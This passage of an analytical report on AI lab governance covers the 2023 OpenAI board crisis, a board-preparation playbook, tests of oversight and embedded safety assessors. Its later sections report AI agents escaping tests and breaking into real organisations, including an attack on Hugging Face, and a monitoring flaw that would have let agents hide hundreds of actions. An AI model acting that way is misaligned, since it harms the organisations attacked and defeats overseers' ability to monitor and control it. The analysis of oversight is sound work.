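On Monday night the directors had as much legal power as they had on Friday. After Altman and Brockman left, the board had four members, and three of them could still outvote Sutskever. They could have kept Shear as chief executive and accepted the resignations. But they might have ended up controlling a company with very few people left to run it, while the same researchers built the same kind of models at Microsoft, with no charity overseeing them.

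That possibility helped persuade the board to settle. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The directors had a duty to the mission, and keeping control of a company without employees would have done little for it.

A strike or walkout is hard to organise when each person fears being the only one to leave. At OpenAI, every employee could see from the letter how many colleagues had signed, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made leaving much less risky. Signing carried little risk in any case, because nobody would have to resign if the threat worked. More people therefore signed than would have left, but the directors had no safe way to find out how many would.

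Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the removal put the sale at risk. An engineer who owned 0.01 per cent of the company would have held shares worth $8.6 million at that price. OpenAI's independent directors held no shares, so, unlike the employees, they had no financial stake in the sale.

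Some employees signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she supported Altman's return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her signature counted as support for Altman, though she signed for the outcome she thought would do the least harm.

Microsoft could make a believable offer because it supplied OpenAI's computing power. According to GeekWire, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power away from its own researchers. In return, he made sure Microsoft had access to the technology the partnership produced, and said it would not all disappear if OpenAI collapsed.

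Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Across 770 employees, that would average nearly $38 million each. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He may not have needed to, since the offer put pressure on the directors whatever he intended.

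But Microsoft was also vulnerable. Nadella said it had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", and he worried that a mass departure would hurt both companies. He had reason to prefer an orderly change of chief executive to a collapse, but the board did not warn him beforehand or, in his view, clearly explain its reasons afterwards. He thought jealousy might have played a part and called how the board handled the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

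The board's silence also helped Altman with the staff. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, concludes that the directors came to distrust him but failed to persuade executives and employees. Their case rested on many small incidents, so it was hard to summarize. Some complainants also feared retaliation, and the directors could not easily publish the evidence without exposing them.

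Microsoft's influence continued while OpenAI chose its new directors. Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about candidates. He objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella pointed out that OpenAI's board could have ignored his advice, but a board that had just seen what Microsoft could do was unlikely to ignore it entirely.

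### The review without a written report

The departing directors had made an investigation a condition of leaving, according to the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, and Altman rejoined the board less than four months after losing his seat.

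According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board had acted within its "broad discretion". These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it, as is probably the case in most dismissals. The review therefore does not show that the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman.

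WilmerHale's review supported the directors in some ways. It concluded that their public statement accurately described their decision and reasons, and that their trust in Altman had broken down. It also found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not caused the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the memo's complaints about safety reviews unless the directors cared mainly about whether Altman had told the truth about those reviews. That seems the most likely explanation, although being unable to trust what he told them about safety would also be a safety concern.

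The review criticised the directors for deciding quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's internal problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with the board's claim that it had followed a "deliberative review process".

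Former directors had complained that OpenAI would not share WilmerHale's report. The New Yorker found there was no written report, only oral briefings. Altman told the magazine he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said doubts about the review might require another investigation.

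Oral briefings have a legitimate use. A written report could have exposed employees who spoke in confidence, and Musk, who sued OpenAI shortly before the review ended, might have tried to obtain it. But directors cannot easily check their memory of a briefing years later, and new directors have to trust whoever tells them about it. According to Farrow, WilmerHale's investigations of the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom each produced hundreds of published pages. OpenAI could have kept a full written report confidential and published a version without names.

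The scope of the review is also in dispute. OpenAI said WilmerHale examined the management problems people had raised with the old board and others the firm found itself. thezvi reads the New Yorker's account as showing that the review looked narrowly for possible crimes and was designed to clear Altman. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement that restored him, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

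### Was the board right, overpowered or mistaken?

Fairly strong evidence supports the second half of the claim that the board was right but unprepared. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He had thought about the problem for a year but did not check the claims in his memo. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, but nearly all of them signed the letter.

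Sutskever gave those answers to a lawyer for OpenAI, which had an interest in making the old board look careless. He still had a financial stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. These ties might have led him to favor OpenAI in his answers, but he repeated that he had believed Altman should be removed, and WilmerHale had already reached similar conclusions about the process.

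It is less certain whether the board was right about Altman. Murati, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever all testified that he lacked honesty. Their accounts support each other but are not fully independent, because the directors got much of their information from Sutskever, who got much of his from Murati. The directors also had reasons to defend a decision that had led to three of them losing their seats.

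David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and misleads others about whether it needed one. The Mendocino Voice reports that his opinion assumed Musk's lawyers could prove this had happened. The principle seems sound, but it does not establish what happened to GPT-4 Turbo.

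Others think no board could have won. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, blames the outcome on the "force of raw money power". The share sale and Microsoft's offer support this view. When Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive in 2017, several of the company's largest investors were demanding it, whereas OpenAI's directors had to act against their investors' wishes.

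OpenAI's board made its position much weaker than it had to be. The interim chief executive wanted Altman back, the company's largest partner did not understand the decision, and staff heard far more from Altman's side. The directors also had a weekend before Microsoft announced that it was hiring him. A well-prepared board might still have lost, but one failed attempt does not show that every attempt would fail.

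The third possibility is that the directors misjudged the case. They relied on unchecked accusations and did not hear Altman's side. Personal conflict may also have affected them. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever recalled as praising Anthropic. Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. Directors may more readily believe accusations against someone who threatens their seat.

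The directors probably had enough reason to stop trusting Altman, but they had too little verified evidence to persuade anyone else. It is harder to say whether they should have dismissed him that week. With better preparation, they would have had a fair chance of succeeding and might have found that a smaller step was enough.

### What a board should prepare

Preparation makes a leak more likely, because more people know about the plan for longer. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in any week. If six people prepare for four weeks, the chance of a leak is about 38 per cent. If the board tells another twenty people one day before the announcement, the chance that any of them leaks the plan is only about 6 per cent. A board should therefore keep the early group very small and leave the wider briefings until the last day.

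A board should first prepare a record of its reasons for the removal. For each incident, the record should include what the chief executive said, what was true, who knows this directly and why it mattered. At OpenAI, such a record might have shown whether the claim about GPT-4 Turbo was correct, and it would have made the case less dependent on Murati. Checking every incident takes weeks, and each interview could alert the chief executive. But a board can keep notes of misleading answers as they happen, with almost no risk of alerting the chief executive.

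The board also needs a successor who has heard the evidence, agrees with the decision and will defend it to angry staff. Murati had given Sutskever most of his evidence, so when she turned against the removal, the board lost both its interim chief executive and its most useful witness. Someone who had agreed to stay for six months might have given employees time to calm down. However, a candidate may tell the chief executive about the plan, or exaggerate the case against him to get the job. Boards can reduce this risk by agreeing on an emergency replacement every year, as many do in case a chief executive falls ill.

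Outside lawyers should not take instructions from the chief executive or his staff. OpenAI's old board had some advisers, whom WilmerHale later interviewed, but it did not carry out a full inquiry before removing the chief executive. Two or three weeks of interviews might have separated the solid accusations from the rumours. The lawyers could also have read OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and told the directors what Microsoft could do if the company collapsed. Using lawyers this way delays the decision, and boards should also watch for advice to say as little as possible in public, which may reduce the risk of a lawsuit but make the decision more likely to fail.

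Hearing the chief executive's side is the hardest step to combine with secrecy. A day's notice would have let Altman correct mistakes, but it would also have let him organise his supporters. The board could have put him on paid leave, told staff that lawyers were investigating specific concerns and heard him within a week. He might well have fought that too, but employees would have found it harder to object to an investigation than to an unexplained dismissal.

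The board should brief a few respected managers, including the heads of research and safety, the evening before it announces the removal. The directors would learn how staff were likely to react, and could postpone the announcement if every manager expected a mass departure. At OpenAI, even one frank conversation with a trusted manager might have corrected Sutskever's belief that employees would not mind much. The managers might warn the chief executive that night, so the board should have its documents ready before the briefing.

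Investors and suppliers come next. The board could have called Nadella a few hours earlier, explained its reasons, and asked him to keep the computers running and delay any job offers. He might have refused or told Altman. The board could also have asked Thrive to confirm that the share sale would go ahead, since confirmation would have removed one of the staff's main worries. At a publicly traded lab, directors would need legal advice before these calls, because telling selected investors about a chief executive's departure could break securities rules.

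A lab can do some of this work years earlier by using several suppliers. Microsoft and OpenAI have since changed their agreement so that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Any single partner should now have less power over OpenAI's board, though the company still needs enormous amounts of computing power from outside suppliers.

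Lastly, the board needs a public explanation, with the successor and at least one director ready to answer questions the same day. The explanation could give two or three examples that the lawyers have checked, say what happens to the staff's shares and promise a fuller account by a fixed date. At OpenAI, this would have given employees something to compare with Altman's version. It might also have harmed the company's reputation, made a quiet settlement harder and identified people who had complained, so directors should choose examples that do not depend on a frightened witness.

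### Milder measures to try first

The 2023 settlement took Altman off the board for a while, required an independent review and added new directors. The old board had the four votes it needed to try all three without dismissing him as chief executive. It could also have limited his authority or set conditions for his keeping the job.

| Measure | What it could have achieved at OpenAI | Main drawback |
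|---|---|---|
| Fill the empty seats with independent directors | A majority that did not depend on Sutskever | New directors might side with Altman |
| Give the chief executive a written list of what he must report | A clear breach if he later withheld something | A list cannot cover every misleading answer |
| Remove him from the board but keep him as chief executive | Discussions and votes without him | He would know that his job was in danger |
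| Give someone else authority over safety exceptions | A check on launches like GPT-4 Turbo | He could still put pressure on that person |
| Put him on paid leave during an investigation | Checked evidence and a chance to hear his side | Staff might treat it as a dismissal |

The order of these steps matters because a warning gives the chief executive time to defend himself. If the directors had warned Altman in October, he might have persuaded Sutskever to change sides or pressed harder for Toner to leave. They would have been safer adding two independent directors first and warning him afterwards. But finding those directors could have taken months, and Altman would have had a vote on them. A board that keeps its seats filled does not have to recruit directors during a dispute.

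Milder measures might also have failed. Altman's reported remark that he could not change his personality suggests that he did not expect to behave differently, though he made it in the hours after he was fired and may not have meant it. Even a failed warning would have helped the board, because the board could then have told staff that he knew the conditions and broke them. But if a chief executive is hiding an immediate danger, the board should skip these steps and use its strongest power.

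### How much disruption a board should risk

Even a director who cares only about safety can reasonably want to avoid disruption. Staff who are looking for new jobs are not watching models closely. If OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft, no separate body with a public mission would have supervised them. A failed removal can also weaken oversight for years. Campbell testified that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

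But OpenAI's recovery shows that a disruption can be short. A week after the settlement, Altman told staff that the company had not lost "a single employee" or a single customer. This was his own account, and he had returned as chief executive, so it does not show what would have happened if the board had held firm. It does suggest that predictions of collapse, including those the executives made to the directors, can be overstated.

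A chief executive who knows the directors will never risk a crisis can ignore them as long as his staff support him. Employees with valuable shares would then have the final say over who runs the lab, and many of them gain from the launches the board is supposed to check. The safety committee's power to halt a release would also weaken, because the chief executive could disregard its order without fearing for his job.

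Toner's remark about destroying the company was defensible in principle, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity should prefer losing its company to letting the company cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI's board had not accused Altman of creating any such danger, and frightened executives were unlikely to support directors who seemed willing to sacrifice their employer. Before removing a chief executive, a board should decide in private what it would accept if most of the staff threatened to leave.

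The board could also announce in advance which acts will get a chief executive dismissed, such as launching a model after the safety committee has halted it or hiding from the board a serious escape by a model. The directors could then explain a dismissal in one sentence, and staff would know the rule before having to take sides. Such rules would not cover a gradual loss of trust like the one at OpenAI, and a careful chief executive could stay just within them. For those cases the board still needs a record, a successor and enough votes.

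## Testing whether oversight works

A regulator, an investor or an engineer considering a job at a lab cannot sit in on its board meetings. They can read its charter, policies and announcements, but a lab with detached oversight can publish all of these too. To tell whether oversight works, they need evidence that powerless overseers would struggle to produce.

### Four tests, and how to pass them on paper

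*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for every lab to explain publicly who inside it can stop a decision, who outside checks it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check. An answer would count only if it included a named decision owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. These conditions are hard to meet with a well-written statement alone. The proposals are based on older safeguards, such as football referees and bank supervisors, and the paper doesn't claim to have shown that they would work at a lab.

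For the model that can help attackers break into computer systems, the lab would have to name the person who approved its launch, and that person must have had the authority to refuse. A lab could appear to meet this requirement by having a product manager sign a form after the chief executive had already decided. It could also name someone responsible for the launch but no one responsible for deciding, months earlier, which attacks to leave out of the tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also want a record of the earlier decisions, including any challenge made beforehand by someone whose pay did not depend on the launch. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names.

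This test is hard to apply to safety committees because their members decide together, though a committee could publish how each member voted. Naming the people behind a decision can also make them too cautious, like a surgeon who turns away the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. Reviewers should ask whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time, even if it turned out badly.

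The date an arrangement took effect, or will take effect, lets an outsider check whether a rule existed before the decision it supposedly governed. The date proves little if the arrangement later lapses, so the outsider also needs to know whether it has stayed in force since. Anthropic's trust, for example, lost its newly announced board majority when a director resigned in May 2026.

A lab could record how many decisions people challenged, how many changed as a result and how long the checking took. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of changed decisions the most informative, because a high number of stops may mean either that the overseers are alert or that the earlier checks are poor. A lab could still inflate its figures by counting trivial objections, such as those to the wording of a press release, so an outsider should be able to read a sample of the changes.

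They also suggest publishing how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a lab builds one model in 120 days and checks it in 30, then builds the next in 60 days and checks it in 45. Checking time has risen from a quarter of building time to three quarters, so reviewers are more likely to have unanswered questions about one model when training of the next begins. No particular ratio is safe or unsafe. A lab could also distort its figures by recording a late start to building or declaring a review finished too soon, so someone outside the lab should record both times.

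The last test is whether anyone has used the power to stop a model, or tried it in front of an independent observer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather see a lab admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its process. They cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but did not use the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

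A lab could appear to pass this test by halting a product nobody cared about or by citing a stop that management ordered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. The pause does not show that the directors could have stopped the model if management had wanted to continue.

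A drill would provide better evidence. An outside observer could pick a large training run without warning, and the committee's chair could order it to be halted. The observer would time how long the run took to stop and note whether anyone tried to overrule the order. OpenAI's "Control Room" can reportedly cut off a model quickly, but a drill would also show whether staff obey a director. An hour's pause would waste some computing power, but it would do much less harm than finding out during an emergency that nobody knew whose order to follow.

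These tests are better at showing whether overseers can act and enforce a decision than whether they learn of the problem. An outsider should also ask how long the first warning took to reach a director. At OpenAI in 2026, eight weeks passed between the first report that models under test had reached the internet and the first known involvement of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

### Applying the tests to OpenAI and Anthropic

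The table applies the tests to each lab's overseers, as distinct from its managers. "Unknown" means that public evidence does not settle the question.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision owner | Partly met. Zico Kolter chairs the committee that can halt a release, but it is unknown who ordered the pauses of 2026 | Partly met. Anthropic has described a risk officer's job in detail, but it is unknown who has the last word on a launch |
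| Date | Met for releases, in October 2025. Unknown for training | Met for the trust's majority on the board, in April 2026, but a seat fell vacant in May |
| Number | Partly met. The committee formally asked for two delays by May 2026. The total number of challenged or changed decisions is unknown | Unknown for the board and the trust |
| Stop used or tested | Partly met. Kolter testified that nobody resisted the two delays. It is unknown whether an outsider observed either | Unknown for the board and the trust |

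OpenAI does better than Anthropic here, but much of the evidence about OpenAI's committee comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Anthropic's directors may have delayed several models without having to say so in court. The unknown entries are therefore a reason to ask Anthropic for figures rather than to conclude that its board does nothing.

OpenAI's partial passes are also open to considerable doubt. Not For Private Gain sees early signs that the Foundation is supervising the company less than was intended in the 2025 agreements and may lack the staff and access to do more. The campaign concedes that much of the relevant information is not public.

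### What published ratings measure

An outsider who doesn't want to do this work can look up a rating. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

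The governance criteria cover how a company makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, board oversight, attitudes to risk, and transparency. The median governance score was only 20 per cent. But a company that copied the best published practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, so the companies could do much better without developing new practices.

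The lowest scores were for independent checks. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for describing an executive in charge of risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found that many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

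These ratings measure written commitments, so a lab could score well by publishing strict rules and ignoring them, while one with a strong committee would score badly if its public document were vague. Scoring also involves judgement, although the full report gives a reason for each of its 780 scores so readers can check them. The ratings are from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a current comparison needs new scores. The December ratings are most useful for finding gaps that a board can ask management to fill.

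Critics have also graded how well OpenAI has kept its agreement with the attorneys general. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent", because the two boards still overlap heavily. It treats Paul Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, as closer to public relations than good governance, but a director appointed for publicity can still be a good one. The graders' verdict was also predictable, because they thought the arrangement could never have worked.

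### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors can check what happens inside a lab. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Labs had long used outside testers, but often only shortly before a launch. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that testers who arrive that late can miss bad behaviour that began in training, or risks from a model that only employees use.

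OpenAI had already tried something similar. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent one researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

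OpenAI received the researchers' full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and they could not independently reveal what it had removed. If the SSC got the full version, the review was probably useful to it. Outsiders could learn that flaws existed but had little way to judge how serious they were.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had tighter limits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI. A September 2026 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office cites a New York Times report that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigators to data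 from one week of the agents' activity. One week of data would not show investigators what the company had missed in the preceding months.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each will study a different question.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, unless it involves the company first |
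| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, which is less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and results about models only OpenAI uses stay private |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, about 500 working days in total, while the three people who investigated the attack had at most 18. It can also examine models before launch, along with their training data and records of what they did. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site and test how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception and manipulation. They are likely to find things the company missed, because even two researchers did so in the summer.

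### The dispute over access

The new assessors still have much less access than employees do. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation.

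That restriction is serious because the first known warnings before the Hugging Face attack came from two employees who emailed senior executives. An assessor who couldn't read those emails or speak freely to the employees who sent them might have learned nothing about the problem. Staff may also be reluctant to talk after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had shared information with outsiders. thezvi reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating for small improvements after Altman had promised them access like an employee's.

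OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and to have the company confirm what they learn informally. Labs also worry that assessors could take secrets to a rival. It is reasonable for OpenAI to protect its training methods, but it could do that by controlling what assessors publish or take away, without deciding which employees they hear from.

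Apollo's terms give it some protection when it publishes, and they are better than those of the summer review. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to hide it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how missing evidence affects its conclusions. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned from an employee and cannot establish another way, but if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

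Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a refusal is justified, though. An assessor might suspect that OpenAI is using trade secrecy to hide a failed test but be unable to prove it without seeing the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes. Assessors would have a stronger position if someone whom management cannot overrule settled them. The SSC could do this, because it has a duty to the mission and can see secrets that OpenAI will not show the public.

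It is unclear whether the SSC receives the assessors' findings directly. Transluce is writing for both the company and the public, and Apollo will publish two reports, but the committee needs to see the results before OpenAI removes anything. Kolter's right to information covers only what the company's board receives, so a report that went only to the head of research might never reach him. The SSC should get every full report the same day management does, and meet the assessors without managers present.

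None of the four projects examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an outside evaluator. Transluce's project comes closest, because Transluce and OpenAI hope to follow it in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work that would include studying how test results affect release decisions. That follow-up may be the most useful of these studies for a board, since even an excellent test does little good if managers release the model regardless of the result.

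Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the assessors' independence by who can dismiss and who pays them. They want labs to pay into a common fund, so that no lab pays the people who check it, and want assessors to be able to stop certain dangerous steps. The current assessors have no such power, and giving it to them would be risky until they have more experience, because they could be wrong and would not bear the consequences of a needless delay. A good intermediate step would be to let them require an urgent meeting of the SSC, which already has some power to act.

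Anthropic's progress on its own pledge is harder to judge. METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, before TecnoAndroid wrote later that month that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on the idea. NPR reports that METR's work raised concerns about how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. Outsiders have therefore examined an important question at Anthropic, but one assessment doesn't show that they have permanent access. The company could settle this by publishing the evaluators' names, starting dates and terms.

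### What outside authority adds

A lab can end a voluntary assessment or refuse to renew it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, adds some political pressure for such assessments. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment more than a penalty.

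An auditor could check whether a lab follows its own rules, which the four assessors don't do. The accord's board committee would add little at OpenAI, which already has the SSC. It could matter more at Meta, another signatory, but Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes for Meta's directors and could replace members who displeased him. A committee there would need protected terms for its members and its own staff before outsiders should rely on it much.

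ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Those agreements are narrower than a full audit. If OpenAI treats them as enough to meet those commitments, the accord may certify assessments whose scope the company helped to set.

State law can bind a lab that would prefer no oversight. California's transparency act requires large labs to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per breach. They also note that it is still unclear what counts as a breach. A million dollars is very little to a company that spends billions on computing power. A lab can also lower its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework, which is a reason for legislators to set some of the commitments themselves.

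A state law that required audits would stop a lab from ending one because it disliked the findings. But an auditor chosen and paid by the lab might still hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a valuable client. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars a year, and neither firm survived the scandal over Enron's accounts. An audit law would work better if a public body approved the auditors, rotated them and required them to send serious findings to the state as well as the board. Smaller labs might struggle to pay for audits, so the law should apply only to labs training the most capable models.

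California has gone further and sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in November 2026, naming both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to ITPro, he said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

These are allegations. OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, but that does not establish the other 79 incidents or the claim about the company's culture. The figure also depends on what the state counts as a loss of control. An agent that reads a file it should not have opened is much less alarming than one that breaks into another company.

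Before the suit, OpenAI had answered similar criticism by pointing to its internal channels for staff concerns. In August, after two outside testers reported models going beyond the limits of their tests, OpenAI (2026) explained that some tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so they do not show how the company's public products normally behave. This is a fair point about the products, but it does not explain why a test failed to contain the model, the question the Hugging Face attack raised.

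The lawsuit could reveal more than any assessor could, because a state can question witnesses under oath and ask a court to order a company to hand over emails and minutes. Musk's case produced the best public evidence about the 2023 dismissal and the SSC's delays. Since the Foundation is also a defendant, the state may ask what its directors knew and did. Bonta has an unusual advantage here because he negotiated their duties in 2025. Lawsuits are slow, though, and the parties may settle before a court rules. Directors who expect questions in court may also write down less, which would make them harder to judge.

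### What the incidents of 2026 can show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have very different structures, but all four have disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. None of those structures was enough to prevent such an attack, so the number of attacks is a poor basis for ranking the labs' boards.

The number of escapes each lab reports does not show which structure works best, because it depends on how thoroughly the lab searches. Suppose one lab has 20 escapes and searches all its records, while another has 100 escapes and searches a tenth of its records. The first will report 20 and the second about 10, so the second will appear twice as safe although it had five times as many escapes. A board that insists on a thorough search can therefore make its own lab look less safe.

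Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems without permission, or about one case per 35,000 records. Anthropic's count of break-ins isn't comparable with California's figure of 80, which is the state's count of a wider and disputed category.

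The labs also differ in how much dangerous testing they do. A company that gives thousands of agents difficult hacking tasks will probably have more escapes than one that mostly tests writing assistants, even if it has better directors. Some incidents also involved outside testing firms, and a lab's board could influence those firms' mistakes only through the lab's contract with them.

Outsiders can learn more about oversight from the delays than from the totals. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's cases went back to April, but it did not disclose them until 30 July and had searched for them only after its rival's disclosure. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore had weak monitoring despite having a separate body with a public mission. The two bodies may still have made a difference once they knew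 about the cases, for example by insisting on a wider search, but the public record does not show whether they did.

Better comparisons would need the same information from every lab. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a starting point because several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, so it could show whether a lab was improving. But the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and a lab with a poor record has more reason to refuse.

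Labs could make future reports comparable by stating, for every serious escape, when it began, when an employee first noticed it, when a director first heard about it, and what share of the records the lab searched. Outsiders could then see whether warnings were reaching the board faster, even in a year when reported escapes increased.
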